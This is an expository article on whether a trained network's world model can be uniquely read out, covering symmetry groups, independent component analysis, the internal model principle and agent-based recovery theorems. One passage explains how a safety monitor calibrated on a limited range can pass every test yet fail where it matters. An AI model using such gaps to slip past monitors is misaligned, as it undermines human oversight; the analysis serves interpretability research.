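# Identifiability of Learned Representations: Can a Trained Network's World Model Be Uniquely Read Out?

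## World models, representations and what it means to identify them

A world model is an internal state that represents the state of an environment, together with a rule for how that state changes over time and under actions. The idea is older than machine learning. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the human mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Today the term is mostly used for neural networks, some of which have a world model by design. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces this approach to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module and trained it to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Other networks are trained on a task without such a module, and researchers then search their activations for something that behaves like a model.

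In the second case, two people can study the same network and disagree about what its model is. Identifiability theory is about when the evidence settles such a disagreement. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited evidence would leave only one possible value for it.

### An arm seen through a camera

Suppose a robot arm has two joints, a shoulder and an elbow, and a network receives only camera images of it. The joint angles, z = (z₁, z₂), are latent variables, which means they help produce the images but nobody observes them directly. The mixing function g turns angles into an image, x = g(z). It depends on the arm's geometry, the lighting and the lens, and it is highly nonlinear. The encoder f is the part of the network that turns an image into a representation, a vector of activations, which here has two numbers. The composition h = f∘g maps the true angles to the learned coordinates,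 and most of the theory concerns what h can look like after training. A readout is a function applied to the activations to recover a stated quantity, such as the elbow angle. A readout fitted on examples with known angles is called a probe.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They trained an encoder on images of a simulated two-joint arm without giving it the joint angles. When the poses came from a Gaussian random process and the paired training images showed similar poses, a linear readout recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95, where 1 means perfect recovery. When the poses came instead from 10,000 episodes of an arm under a trained control policy, a linear function of the angles accounted for at most half of the variance in the representation. The arm, the rendering and the training objective were the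 same in both cases, so whether a linear readout can recover the angles accurately depends on the data as well as on the network.

A full world model of the arm also needs a transition rule, z′ = F(z, a), which gives the next pose after motor command a. Any invertible function φ defines a change of coordinates that relabels every pose z as ẑ = φ(z). The relabelled model has the transition rule F̂(ẑ, a) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(ẑ), a)) and the mixing function ĝ(ẑ) = g(φ⁻¹(ẑ)). It produces the same images as the original after every sequence of commands, so no test of its predictions can distinguish the two models.

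### From parameters to representations

Statisticians studied a version of this problem long before neural networks. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) give the standard definition in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of the parameters θ. It is identifiable if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂, which means that different parameter values always give different distributions of observable data.

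Their example is a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. If a computer instead draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads about 84% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. More tosses or a better estimation method can't distinguish these two cases, because the model gives both the same probability of heads.

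Neural networks do not meet this definition, because different parameters can compute the same function. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, point out that this happens when two neurons in a hidden layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing connections. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of such relabellings at no less than the product of the factorials of the layer widths, which is about 13 trillion for two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some networks also have continuous families of equivalent parameters. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) covers activation functions for which scaling the input by a positive number scales the output equally. With these functions, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive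 number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing anything downstream.

Few people care which of these trillions of parameter settings a training run finds. Roeder and colleagues therefore defined identifiability in terms of the representation function f, asking whether two trained networks assign the same vectors to the same inputs. This removes much of the redundancy but not all of it. Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change the output, but it swaps two coordinates of the hidden representation. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the activation function only rescales the hidden vector by an amount that depends on its length. Rotating the entire hidden layer then leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights undo the rotation.

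The definition therefore has to allow some transformations, and theorists state results "up to a group". A group here is a set of invertible transformations that includes the inverse of each member and the composition of any two. These conditions make "the same up to the group" behave like ordinary sameness, so if network A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a more empirical identifiability theory, uses colour as its example. Red-green-blue values and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colours and yield identical images, so the theory puts them in one class. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) applies the same idea to whole world models, using the example of a robot facing a red block and a blue block on a table. One model might store the red block in slot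 one and another in slot two. If the action labels change to match, both models make the same predictions and decisions, and a definition requiring strict equality would separate them for no good reason.

### What each group leaves unknown

Four groups recur throughout the literature. Each one in the table contains the one below it. (The table measures angles from the average pose, which disposes of constant offsets.)

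| Group | Learned coordinates h(z) | What remains open for two joint angles |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth invertible maps | φ(z), for any smooth φ with a smooth inverse | an entire function |
| Invertible linear maps | Az, for an invertible matrix A | four numbers |
| Rotations and reflections | Qz, for an orthogonal matrix Q | one angle, plus whether to reflect |
| Signed permutations | the angles themselves, perhaps reordered or with flipped signs | one of eight arrangements |

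Smooth invertible maps preserve very little. One of the test functions that Klindt and colleagues used turns each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, which winds the plane into a spiral. Suppose h applied this function to the arm's joint angles. As the shoulder alone moves from 0 to 0.5 to 1 radian, the learned coordinates go from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) to (−1, 0). Both coordinates change although the elbow never moved. Different poses still get different coordinates and neighbouring poses stay neighbours, but the map does not preserve straight lines, distances or the separation of the joints into their own coordinates. If the poses are Gaussian, the spiral can't be detected from the statistics of the coordinates either, because it returns exactly the same Gaussian distribution.

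Restricting the maps to linear ones helps a great deal. The learned coordinates might be (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂). Each mixes the joints, but equal steps of a joint now produce equal steps in the representation, and a pose halfway between two others stays halfway. Without noise, two labelled poses are enough to work out the matrix, provided neither is a multiple of the other, and the resulting readout holds for every pose. But a linear map does not preserve size. In this example, one radian of shoulder movement shifts the representation by about 2.24 units and one radian of elbow movement by about 1.41, so an observer without labels could not tell which joint had moved further.

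Rotations and reflections preserve size as well, so the distance between two representations equals the distance between the two poses. But we still can't tell how much of a movement belongs to the shoulder and how much to the elbow. After a 45-degree rotation, for example, one coordinate tracks the sum of the two angles and the other tracks their difference. Factor analysis, the oldest latent-variable method, has this ambiguity when the latent variables are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Their joint distribution is then the same in every direction, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the rotation drops out of the formula for the data's distribution.

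After a signed permutation, each learned coordinate still corresponds to one joint. Such a representation is called disentangled because each coordinate depends on only one true latent variable. An observer still does not know which coordinate is the elbow, or whether a larger value means it is more or less bent. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) regards this as about as far as one can usually go, since the direction of a coordinate is arbitrary. Horizontal position, for example, can be measured from left to right or from right to left. The unit of measurement is equally arbitrary, and theorists usually fix it by giving every coordinate a variance of one.

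The ladder leaves out some results that give each joint its own coordinate but determine that coordinate only up to an unknown increasing function. The resulting representation is disentangled but not linear, so it belongs beside the linear groups rather than on a rung between them.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

A learned representation can be the same, up to a group H of transformations, as the representation from another training run or as the true latent variables. Nelson and colleagues distinguish these two cases, which earlier work often conflated. They call a representation statistically identifiable up to H if, for any two optimal training runs with encoders f₁ and f₂, some h in H gives f₁ = h∘f₂. They call it structurally identifiable if, for every optimal run with encoder f, some h in H gives h∘f = u, where u is the function that returns the true latent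 variables. Both definitions include a tolerance ε because real networks never match exactly. Reizinger and colleagues make nearly the same distinction using the terms "relative" and "absolute", though their absolute version ties the learned model more closely to the process that generated the data.

Structural identifiability is the stronger property, because two runs that both match the truth also match each other. If h₁∘f₁ = u and h₂∘f₂ = u, then f₁ = h₁⁻¹∘h₂∘f₂, and h₁⁻¹∘h₂ is in the group. If each run matches the truth only to within δ, and the group consists of rotations and reflections, the two runs match each other to within 2δ.

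The reverse implication fails. If a training objective rewarded the network only for tracking the arm's fingertip, every run might learn just the fingertip's position. The runs would then agree, but none would contain the joint angles, because a two-joint arm can usually reach a given point with the elbow bent either way. Nelson and colleagues give a simpler example from statistics. If a straight line is fitted to data from a curve, every fit returns the same line under the usual conditions, even though that line doesn't match the curve.

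In practice, the two properties call for different evidence. Anyone with enough computing power can train a model twice and compare the results, and several groups have done so for language and image models. Checking a representation against the truth requires knowing the true latent variables, which are available in a simulator but not for photographs or text. For such data, a structural claim rests on assumptions about how the world produced the data, and Nelson and colleagues note that at least one common assumption of this kind cannot be tested without those variables. Most theorems about either property also assume infinite data and perfect optimisation, and Reizinger and colleagues centre their critique on the gap between this ideal and real training.

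### Three questions about one network

Anyone who claims to have read a world model out of a trained network is answering three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Whether the internal state is unique is a question about the network and its training. It asks whether the task, the data and the architecture force h into one small group, or whether an equally good network could have held the spiral. The internal model principle of control theory is relevant here because it gives conditions under which a controller must contain a model of the signals it has to track or cancel. Also relevant are the proofs that observations alone cannot determine the latent variables.

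Whether a reading method finds that state, and finds it uniquely, depends on the choice of readout, even when every activation is recorded. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require the readout to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones, because a sufficiently complicated readout could compute the state itself. They add three checks. First, if an equally simple function of the raw pixels gives the elbow angle, finding the angle in the activations reveals little about what the network has learned. Second, if a simple function of the network's output gives the angle, as when the task is to report it, the task nearly guaranteed that the angle would be in the activations. Third, a network can contain a model without using it. For example, the angles might be in one part of the activations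 while the motor commands depend only on the other part. To rule that out, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Whether the parts of the state match human concepts depends on whose concepts we use. Joint angles suit an engineer, but fingertip position and the direction of the elbow's bend give the same information in most poses. A bystander may only want to know whether the arm is about to knock over a glass. Li and colleagues concede that the class of human-interpretable functions is vague and that researchers often have to rely on human labellers to define it. We can't use an identifiability theorem to choose among these vocabularies unless its assumptions already include the choice.

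All three bear on any plan to check an AI system by inspecting its model of the world. Such a plan is attractive because behavioural tests cover only the situations someone has tried. Li and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that perfectly predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe but has nothing worth calling a model of the game, and they note that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new conditions. Inspection could help answer that question, but how much depends on the group. Suppose a safety monitor must raise an alarm when the elbow bends past 90 degrees, but its designers can calibrate it only on poses below 60. If the representation is linear in the angles, the calibration also holds for larger angles. If the theory guarantees only a smooth invertible map, the representation can be perfectly linear below 60 degrees and warped above, so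 the monitor can pass every test and then fail in the range it was built for. Checking that a second trained network agrees with the first would not expose the fault, since both may be warped in the same way.

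## What the internal model principle fixes and what it leaves free

Many control systems must cancel or follow an outside signal. A cruise control must hold a car's speed as the slope of the road changes, and a telescope mount must follow a star across the sky. Under the conditions of the internal model principle, a controller that does this perfectly must contain a model of whatever generates the signal. In the simplest case, a controller that removes every constant disturbance typically contains an integrator, a component that accumulates past errors and holds its value once the error reaches zero. An integrator is a model of a source of constant signals because it can hold any constant value.

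Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the principle for linear systems that keep regulating after small changes in their parameters. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a version that uses only sets and functions. Because this version has no coordinates, it shows more clearly which parts of a model the principle determines.

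### The theorem and its proof

The total system has three parts. The environment (Wonham's "exosystem") generates the signal and runs by itself. The plant is the thing under control, such as the car, and the controller steers it. A total state x lists the states of all three, and there are finitely many total states. The function α gives the next total state, α_E gives the next environment state, and γ picks out the controller's part of x. K is the set of total states in which the tracking error is zero. Wonham makes four assumptions:

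1. Internal stability. Each environment state e has its own total state i(e), and these total states keep pace with the environment, so that α(i(e)) = i(α_E(e)). Call the set of them M. From every starting point, the system enters M after finitely many steps and stays there.
2. Perfect regulation. M lies inside K, so the tracking error is zero once the system has settled.
3. Error feedback. Inside K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The idea is that the outside world reaches the controller only through the tracking error, and in K there is no error.
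4. Detectability. Two different states in M never produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

Three conclusions follow. First, exactly one function α_C on controller states satisfies α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K, so the controller has its own dynamics while the error is zero. Second, α_C(m(e)) = m(α_E(e)), where m(e) = γ(i(e)) is the controller state that accompanies environment state e once the system has settled. Stepping the environment forward and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same result as looking up the controller state first and stepping that forward. Third, m is one-to-one, so the controller has a different state for each state of the environment.

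To prove the first conclusion, for each controller state c that occurs in K, take any x in K whose controller part is c and set α_C(c) = γ(α(x)). By error feedback, every such x gives the same value, and no other function on these controller states satisfies the equation. The second conclusion is the same equation applied to M, which lies inside K. For the third, suppose two states in M have the same controller part. Their controller parts then agree at every later step, so by detectability the two states are the same.

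The assumptions already supply much of the model. Internal stability guarantees that the function m exists, error feedback ensures that the controller can run through the sequence of states without outside input, and detectability ensures that m merges none of them. Error feedback seems the most demanding of the four assumptions, because many real controllers keep responding to small errors and never become autonomous. Wonham shows that it need not be assumed, because it follows if regulation stays perfect across a rich enough range of changes to the environment and the plant.

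Detectability is easier to relax. Wonham notes that if the controller never distinguishes certain environment states, one can merge them and apply the theorem to the merged states. For example, a controller that registers only whether a target is on an odd or an even cell of a six-cell ring may contain a faithful model of a two-state environment. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) allows such merging in its definition of a model. One system models another if there is a function from the modelled system onto the model that commutes with the dynamics. Under that definition, a one-state system models every system that runs by itself. So the claim that a controller contains a model tells us little until we know which states the model distinguishes.

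### A target on a ring

Suppose a target moves clockwise around a ring of five cells, one cell per step. A chaser on the same ring moves one cell clockwise if it shares the target's cell, and otherwise stays still. The controller's state is the chaser's position.

All four assumptions hold. From any start, the target reaches the stationary chaser within four steps, and the two then move together permanently. M and K are both the set of five total states in which the chaser and target share a cell. Within that set, the chaser's next position depends only on its present one, and the target's cell can be read from the chaser's position. By the theorem, the chaser contains a faithful model of the target.

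Now suppose an engineer opens the chaser but cannot see the ring. The engineer finds a memory that cycles through five states, a, b, c, d and e, in that order. There are 5! = 120 ways to match the five memory states to the five cells. A matching respects the dynamics if successive memory states go with successive cells. Once we choose a cell for a, the other four follow, so only 5 of the 120 matchings respect the dynamics. Nothing inside the chaser distinguishes the true matching, m, from the other four, because m comes from i, which describes the whole system, and the engineer can see only the controller's part of that system.

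The count of five also relies on knowing how the target moves, as the table shows.

| What the engineer knows about the target | Matchings left |
|---|---|
| It visits five cells in a repeating cycle | 120 |
| It also moves the same number of cells each time | 20 |
| It moves one cell each time, in an unknown direction | 10 |
| It moves one cell clockwise each time | 5 |
| The same, plus one sighting of the target and the memory state together | 1 |

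In the first row, the engineer has learned only that the world contains something with five states in a cycle. This resembles the situation the mathematician Max Newman complained about in 1928, in which we know the world's structure and nothing else. In the last row, a single labelled example is enough.

In the first conclusion, "unique" means that a given controller, with its states already named, has only one set of dynamics. Successful controllers can still differ. If σ is any permutation of the memory states, a controller with dynamics σ∘α_C∘σ⁻¹ and matching σ∘m also satisfies the theorem. Relabelling the chaser's memory in all 120 ways produces 24 different transition tables, each compatible with five matchings.

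Those five matchings differ by rotations of the ring, which leave the target's rule of motion unchanged. In general, if two one-to-one matchings use the same controller states and both respect the dynamics, they differ by a symmetry of the environment's dynamics. An environment with less symmetry therefore allows fewer such matchings. If the five cells formed a row, and the target moved right until it reached the last cell and stayed there, only one of the 120 matchings would respect the dynamics.

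The same symmetries appear in Wonham's treatment of robustness. Wonham quotes Mark Twain's account of learning to pilot a steamboat, in which the older pilot advises steering by the shape of the river in one's head. The river wanders, but according to Wonham, a small perturbation moves the environment to a neighbouring trajectory of the same dynamics, and any of these trajectories can serve as the shape the pilot learns. On the ring, this means the chaser's structure contains the pattern of the target's motion but no information about which cell is which.

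### The linear case and its eigenvalues

With continuous states the freedom is larger, but it has the same form. Suppose a disturbance oscillates sinusoidally at ω radians per second. Its state w, a position and a velocity, obeys ẇ = Qw, where the dot means rate of change and Q has rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0). A linear internal model has a state z = Tw for some invertible matrix T, so z obeys ż = Fz with F = TQT⁻¹. The change from Q to F is called a similarity transformation.

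For ω = 2, the rows of Q are (0, 1) and (−4, 0). If the controller stores z₁ = 2w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ + w₂, the rows of F are (−6, 8) and (−5, 6). The two matrices have no entries in common, but both have eigenvalues 2i and −2i, so both describe an undamped oscillation at 2 radians per second. Someone who examines only the controller can work out that the disturbance oscillates at this frequency without dying away, but can't tell which combination of z₁ and z₂ is the position.

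Knowing Q as well as F reduces the free parameters in T from four to two, just as knowing the target's motion helped on the ring. Replacing T by T(aI + bQ), with a and b not both zero, leaves F unchanged. The extra factor rescales the oscillation and shifts it in time, so amplitude and phase remain unknown. The five rotations of the ring were also shifts in time.

In more complicated environments, the dynamics may or may not be enough to match parts of the internal state to parts of the environment. If the disturbance consists of two oscillators with different frequencies, 4 of the 16 numbers in T are undetermined, an amplitude and a phase for each oscillator, and the dynamics alone show which part of the internal state belongs to which oscillator. If the frequencies are equal, 8 numbers are undetermined and the dynamics can't distinguish the oscillators. The second case matters because Francis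 and Wonham found that robust control of several variables requires a "suitably reduplicated model" of the outside signals, so the redundancy that makes a controller robust can also make its internal state harder to read.

### Sontag's version

The linear and abstract versions both assume a system already divided into plant and controller. This suits engineering better than biology, where nobody has made that division. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* requires neither the division nor robustness. Its theorem concerns a system with input u, state x and output y, where y tends to zero for every input in some class, such as all constant signals or all sinusoids of one frequency.

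A further assumption is needed, because a system whose output is always zero would pass this test without containing anything. Sontag assumes signal detection, meaning that the output must reflect sudden changes in the input. More exactly, for some r, the r-th derivative of the output y is the first to depend directly on the input u, and it has the form b + au, where a and b depend on the state and a is never zero. Nonlinear systems must also meet two technical conditions, one of them quite strong. The signals must come from an environment that keeps returning close to each of its earlier states.

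The definition of an internal model makes the ambiguity explicit. A system contains one if "there is a change of coordinates" that splits its state into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The only outside input to z₂ is y, so ż₂ = f₂(y, z₂). When y is zero, z₂ must be able to generate every signal u in the class through some readout φ, with φ(z₂(t)) = u(t). The change of coordinates can be any smooth invertible map that puts the equations in this form, so the ambiguity belongs to the top rung of the ladder of groups, the one that includes the spiral.

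Sontag's example is a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration of a chemical. Its two variables are the concentrations of free and bound receptors. Neither is an integrator, but their sum is, because its rate of change equals y, the difference between the cell's current activity and its resting level. The sum therefore stays constant whenever activity is at its resting level. This sum is the internal model, so a biologist who examined the two concentrations one at a time would not find it.

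Sontag's proof also gives a method for reading the model. When y stays at zero, so do all its derivatives, and b + au = 0 gives u = −b/a. The first part of the state is also zero at such times, so this formula depends only on z₂, and it is the readout φ. Anyone who has the equations of the whole system, including where the input enters, can therefore compute the outside signal from the internal state without labelled examples. Warping the coordinates of z₂ changes the formula for φ but not its value, so the coordinates remain arbitrary even though the input channel fixes the signal's meaning.

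### Minimal realisations

Systems theorists proved a cleaner uniqueness result for a related problem. A realisation is a model with internal states that reproduces a given relation between inputs and outputs. It is minimal if it has no unnecessary states, which for linear systems means that inputs can reach every state and outputs can distinguish every pair of states. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that any two minimal linear realisations of the same behaviour differ only by an invertible matrix T. If one has matrices A, B and C for its dynamics, inputs and outputs, the other has TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹. In the 1970s Héctor Sussmann proved a similar result for nonlinear systems under regularity conditions, with a smooth invertible map in place of T.

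Between any two given minimal realisations there is only one such T. Amplitude and phase were not fixed in the oscillator example because we compared only the dynamics, whereas two realisations also share their inputs and outputs. Sontag proves a lemma that covers the oscillator once we add an output. Suppose an observable linear environment emits a signal, and an observable internal model can reproduce that signal from suitable starting states. Then each environment state w has exactly one matching internal state Tw, the map T is linear and one-to-one, and FT = TQ. In the example with ω = 2, let the signal be the position w₁. Since w₁ = z₁ − z₂, requiring z₁ − z₂ to equal the signal fixes both amplitude and phase.

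Even so, we need one realisation in terms we understand before we can translate the other into it. If physicists have written down a minimal model of the pendulum, T translates a controller's internal state into position and velocity. Without such a model, the theorem gives a family of equivalent descriptions and no reason to prefer any of them. For linear systems these descriptions differ by a matrix, and for nonlinear ones they can differ by the spiral.

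### How easily a system qualifies

Imran Thobani has objected that the principle applies to systems nobody would describe as modelling anything. One example is a radioactive rock on a shore where high and low waves alternate every hour. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves, while a low first wave drags it to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's radioactivity declines predictably, so we can use it to tell whether an even or an odd number of hours has passed. Together with the rock's location, this reveals whether the present wave is high or low. Because the rock's state changes without outside influence and stays in step with the waves, the principle, taken literally, implies that the rock models the sea.

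Two accurate clocks in different towns are a simpler example. You can tell either clock's reading from the other's, but they run independently, so moving the hands of one doesn't affect the other. Baltieri and colleagues call a model trivial when the total system splits into two parts that don't influence each other and the model is one of those parts. Each clock is a trivial model of the pair in this sense.

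One could reply by invoking Wonham's first assumption, that the system reaches M from every starting point. Wonham calls this assumption crucial, although the short proof uses only the fact that the system never leaves M once there. Two clocks don't satisfy the assumption, because clocks that start three hours apart stay that way. The chaser on the ring does satisfy it, as would a clock that resets itself to a broadcast time signal.

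The rock is a harder case because whether it satisfies the assumption depends on which states we count. If the environment has just two states, high and low, the rock fails because it can settle into either of two cycles, one on the beach and one on the seabed, and M can contain only one of them. A critic can make the rock pass by adding the hour's parity to the environment's state and leaving out every combination that never arises. The assumption therefore needs strengthening to include starting points where something has displaced the controller. The rock would then fail, because it would not go back if someone carried it from the beach to the seabed.

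This repair rules out coincidental models but not unused ones. The theorem doesn't require the controller's state to have any useful effect, and Wonham compares the environment to an orchestra and the rest of the system to "an attentive but passive audience". The broadcast-controlled clock would satisfy the theorem even in an empty room, where no one reads it. Li and colleagues' third check tests whether a network uses the model it contains, and the theorem has no equivalent requirement.

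Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that models can be trivial and place the ambiguity in the observer's choices. An observer first chooses a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success, and then a regulating set inside it, which the system never leaves once it has entered. They prove that whenever an agent regulates in this sense, the observer can attribute beliefs about the environment to the agent's states, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. The theorem doesn't require the controller to be autonomous. However, the model depends partly on the observer, since a different choice of regulating set leads to different beliefs.

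With the two clocks, one observer might choose the set in which they agree, and interpret the first clock showing three as believing that the second also shows three. Another might choose the set in which the second clock is three hours ahead, and interpret the same state as a belief that the second shows six. The dynamics of the clocks permit both interpretations, although Virgo and colleagues insist that such choices are not arbitrary, since the patterns in the dynamics that permit an interpretation are real.

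### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Recent theorems about capable agents seem to avoid the ambiguity. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent observes them exactly. They prove that if the agent succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices determine the environment's transition probabilities up to a bounded error.

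We can estimate the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s′ by offering the agent bets. Each bet is an either-or goal that involves trying a in s many times. The agent can succeed if at most k of the tries lead to s′ or if more than k do, but its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. As we raise k, the agent switches its choice when k is near the expected number of tries that lead to s′. Dividing the value of k at the switch by the total number of tries gives an estimate of p.

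If the agent handles goals with up to n successive parts, and its success rate on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the error is at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

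The result is a table of probabilities for named states, with no unknown permutation, but the method relies on names that the experimenter and the agent already share. The experimenter has to name s and s′ to pose the bet, and the agent has to understand those names in the same way. On the ring, asking an agent to bring a token to cell 3 assumes that both parties know which cell that is. If we rotated the labels in the agent's observations and goals together, the method would return a rotated table and nobody would notice. Richens and colleagues call their algorithm unsupervised because its only input is the agent's policy, the rule that turns states and goals into actions. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but the goals fed into the policy contain the labels.

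The method also doesn't use the agent's internal state, so two networks with the same policy give the same table, even if one stores the environment in tidy coordinates and the other in a spiral. Richens and colleagues treat this as an advantage over probes, since their method works without access to the activations. They also note that probing assumes a set of states in advance, but their own theorem does too. By assuming that the agent does well according to its own model, they can recover that model rather than the true dynamics, though this still requires the same given set of states.

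The case where the agent can't see the states shows how much the theorem depends on the labels. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and receive only observations. The extension holds even if every state produces the same observation, which leaves the agent effectively blind. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains it by how the goals are phrased. They refer to the underlying states, so an agent needs the probabilities for those states to choose its first action well. After that, moving at random is good enough, and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

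*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes that second route. Nayebi proves a similar recovery theorem for fully observed environments that requires only good average performance, and it too assumes that the states come with names. Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour in partially observed environments, and so tries to recover predictions of future observations instead. Even these are not always recoverable. A bet on whether an event will happen shows only whether the agent should consider the event more likely than not, and Nayebi constructs two environments whose probabilities differ but in which every such bet has the same best answer.

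Offering each bet against lotteries with known odds solves this problem. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never bets wrongly, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.0025, or a typical error of about 0.05. These probabilities have a clear meaning because they concern actions and observations, which the agent and experimenter share, but they don't determine what the agent's memory means.

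Nayebi has a separate result about memory. Suppose two agents both approach perfect performance on the same bets, and each agent's memory state differs between two histories exactly when those histories call for different confident bets. Then an invertible function converts the first agent's memory states into the second's. Nayebi calls this agreement "up to invertible recoding". It is a form of statistical identifiability in Nelson and colleagues' terms, but a very weak one, since the recoding need not be linear or even smooth. With five memory states, for example, all 120 permutations are invertible recodings.

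## Why observations alone do not determine the hidden variables

An internal model's dynamics do not determine its coordinates, and neither do an agent's choices unless the agent and the experimenter already share names for the states. The statistics of the observations are also insufficient in general. Latent variables such as the two joint angles of an arm can vary independently, while an observed quantity such as the brightness of a pixel usually depends on several of them. A network could therefore find the true latent variables by searching for independent coordinates if no other coordinates were independent. This search succeeds when the mixing function from latent variables to observations is linear, but when it can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many incorrect sets of coordinates are also independent.

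### Linear mixtures

Suppose several people talk at once in a room with as many microphones as people. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices, so x = Az, where x lists the recordings, z lists the voices, and A is an unknown invertible matrix of weights. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices from the recordings alone. If the voices are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the recordings determine them up to order and scale. The scale can't be determined because doubling a voice and halving its column of A gives the same recordings. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the theorem behind this result to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, and credit Comon with bringing it into the ICA literature in 1994.

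For two sources with smooth densities, the proof takes a few lines. First, a linear rescaling makes the recordings uncorrelated with variance one, after which they can differ from the standardised sources only by a rotation or reflection. Suppose then that y is the source vector rotated by an angle θ, and that the coordinates of y are independent too. The log density of y is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed derivative ∂²/∂y₁∂y₂ is zero. In terms of the sources, that derivative equals

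sin θ cos θ (ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log densities of the two sources. It can be zero everywhere if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and then the rotation only reorders the sources and flips signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″(z₁) must equal ℓ₂″(z₂) for every pair of values. Since z₁ and z₂ vary separately, both sides must be constant, and the only log density with a constant second derivative is that of a Gaussian. So the theorem fails only when both sources are Gaussian.

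Plotted against each other, two independent uniform sources centered at zero fill a square evenly. After a 45-degree rotation the square stands on a corner, so when the first coordinate is at its maximum the second must be zero, and the coordinates are no longer independent. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance instead form a round cloud, which has the same distribution after any rotation, so no one can tell from the points whether it has been rotated.

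Practical algorithms use the central limit theorem, which implies that sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable, but only −0.6 for an equal blend of two independent uniform variables. An algorithm that looks for the least Gaussian combinations of the recordings therefore recovers the sources. Psychologists had been doing something similar for decades with varimax, a 1958 method for choosing among the rotations that factor analysis leaves open. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that varimax also rotates the factors towards non-Gaussian solutions.

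### Independent coordinates that are not the sources

In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that nothing like this holds for unrestricted nonlinear mixtures. Independent coordinates always exist, and there are infinitely many sets of them. Their construction, which Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set out in full, extends one that Darmois published in the early 1950s. It turns any two continuous variables x₁ and x₂ into independent uniform ones, using only cumulative distribution functions:

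- y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the share of all observations whose first coordinate is at most x₁.
- y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the same share for the second coordinate, counted only among observations with the same x₁.

Both are percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1, and percentiles are always uniformly distributed. y₂ has the same uniform distribution whatever x₁ is, so knowing x₁ gives no information about y₂. With more variables, one takes each variable's percentile among observations that have the same values for all the earlier variables.

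In the robot arm example, the construction can recover the joint angles or mix them, depending on which measurement we start with. Suppose two tilt sensors report the directions of the upper arm and the forearm. The upper arm's direction is the shoulder angle z₁, and the forearm's is z₁ + z₂, because turning the shoulder also turns the forearm. Let the joint angles be independent and uniform between 0 and 1 radian. If we start with the upper arm, we get the joint angles, y₁ = z₁ and y₂ = z₂. If we start with the forearm and write s for z₁ + z₂, the coordinates are s²/2 and z₁/s when s is at most 1, and a similar pair of formulas covers larger values. With both joints at 0.2, these coordinates are (0.08, 0.5). Bending only the elbow to 0.6 changes both coordinates, giving (0.32, 0.25).

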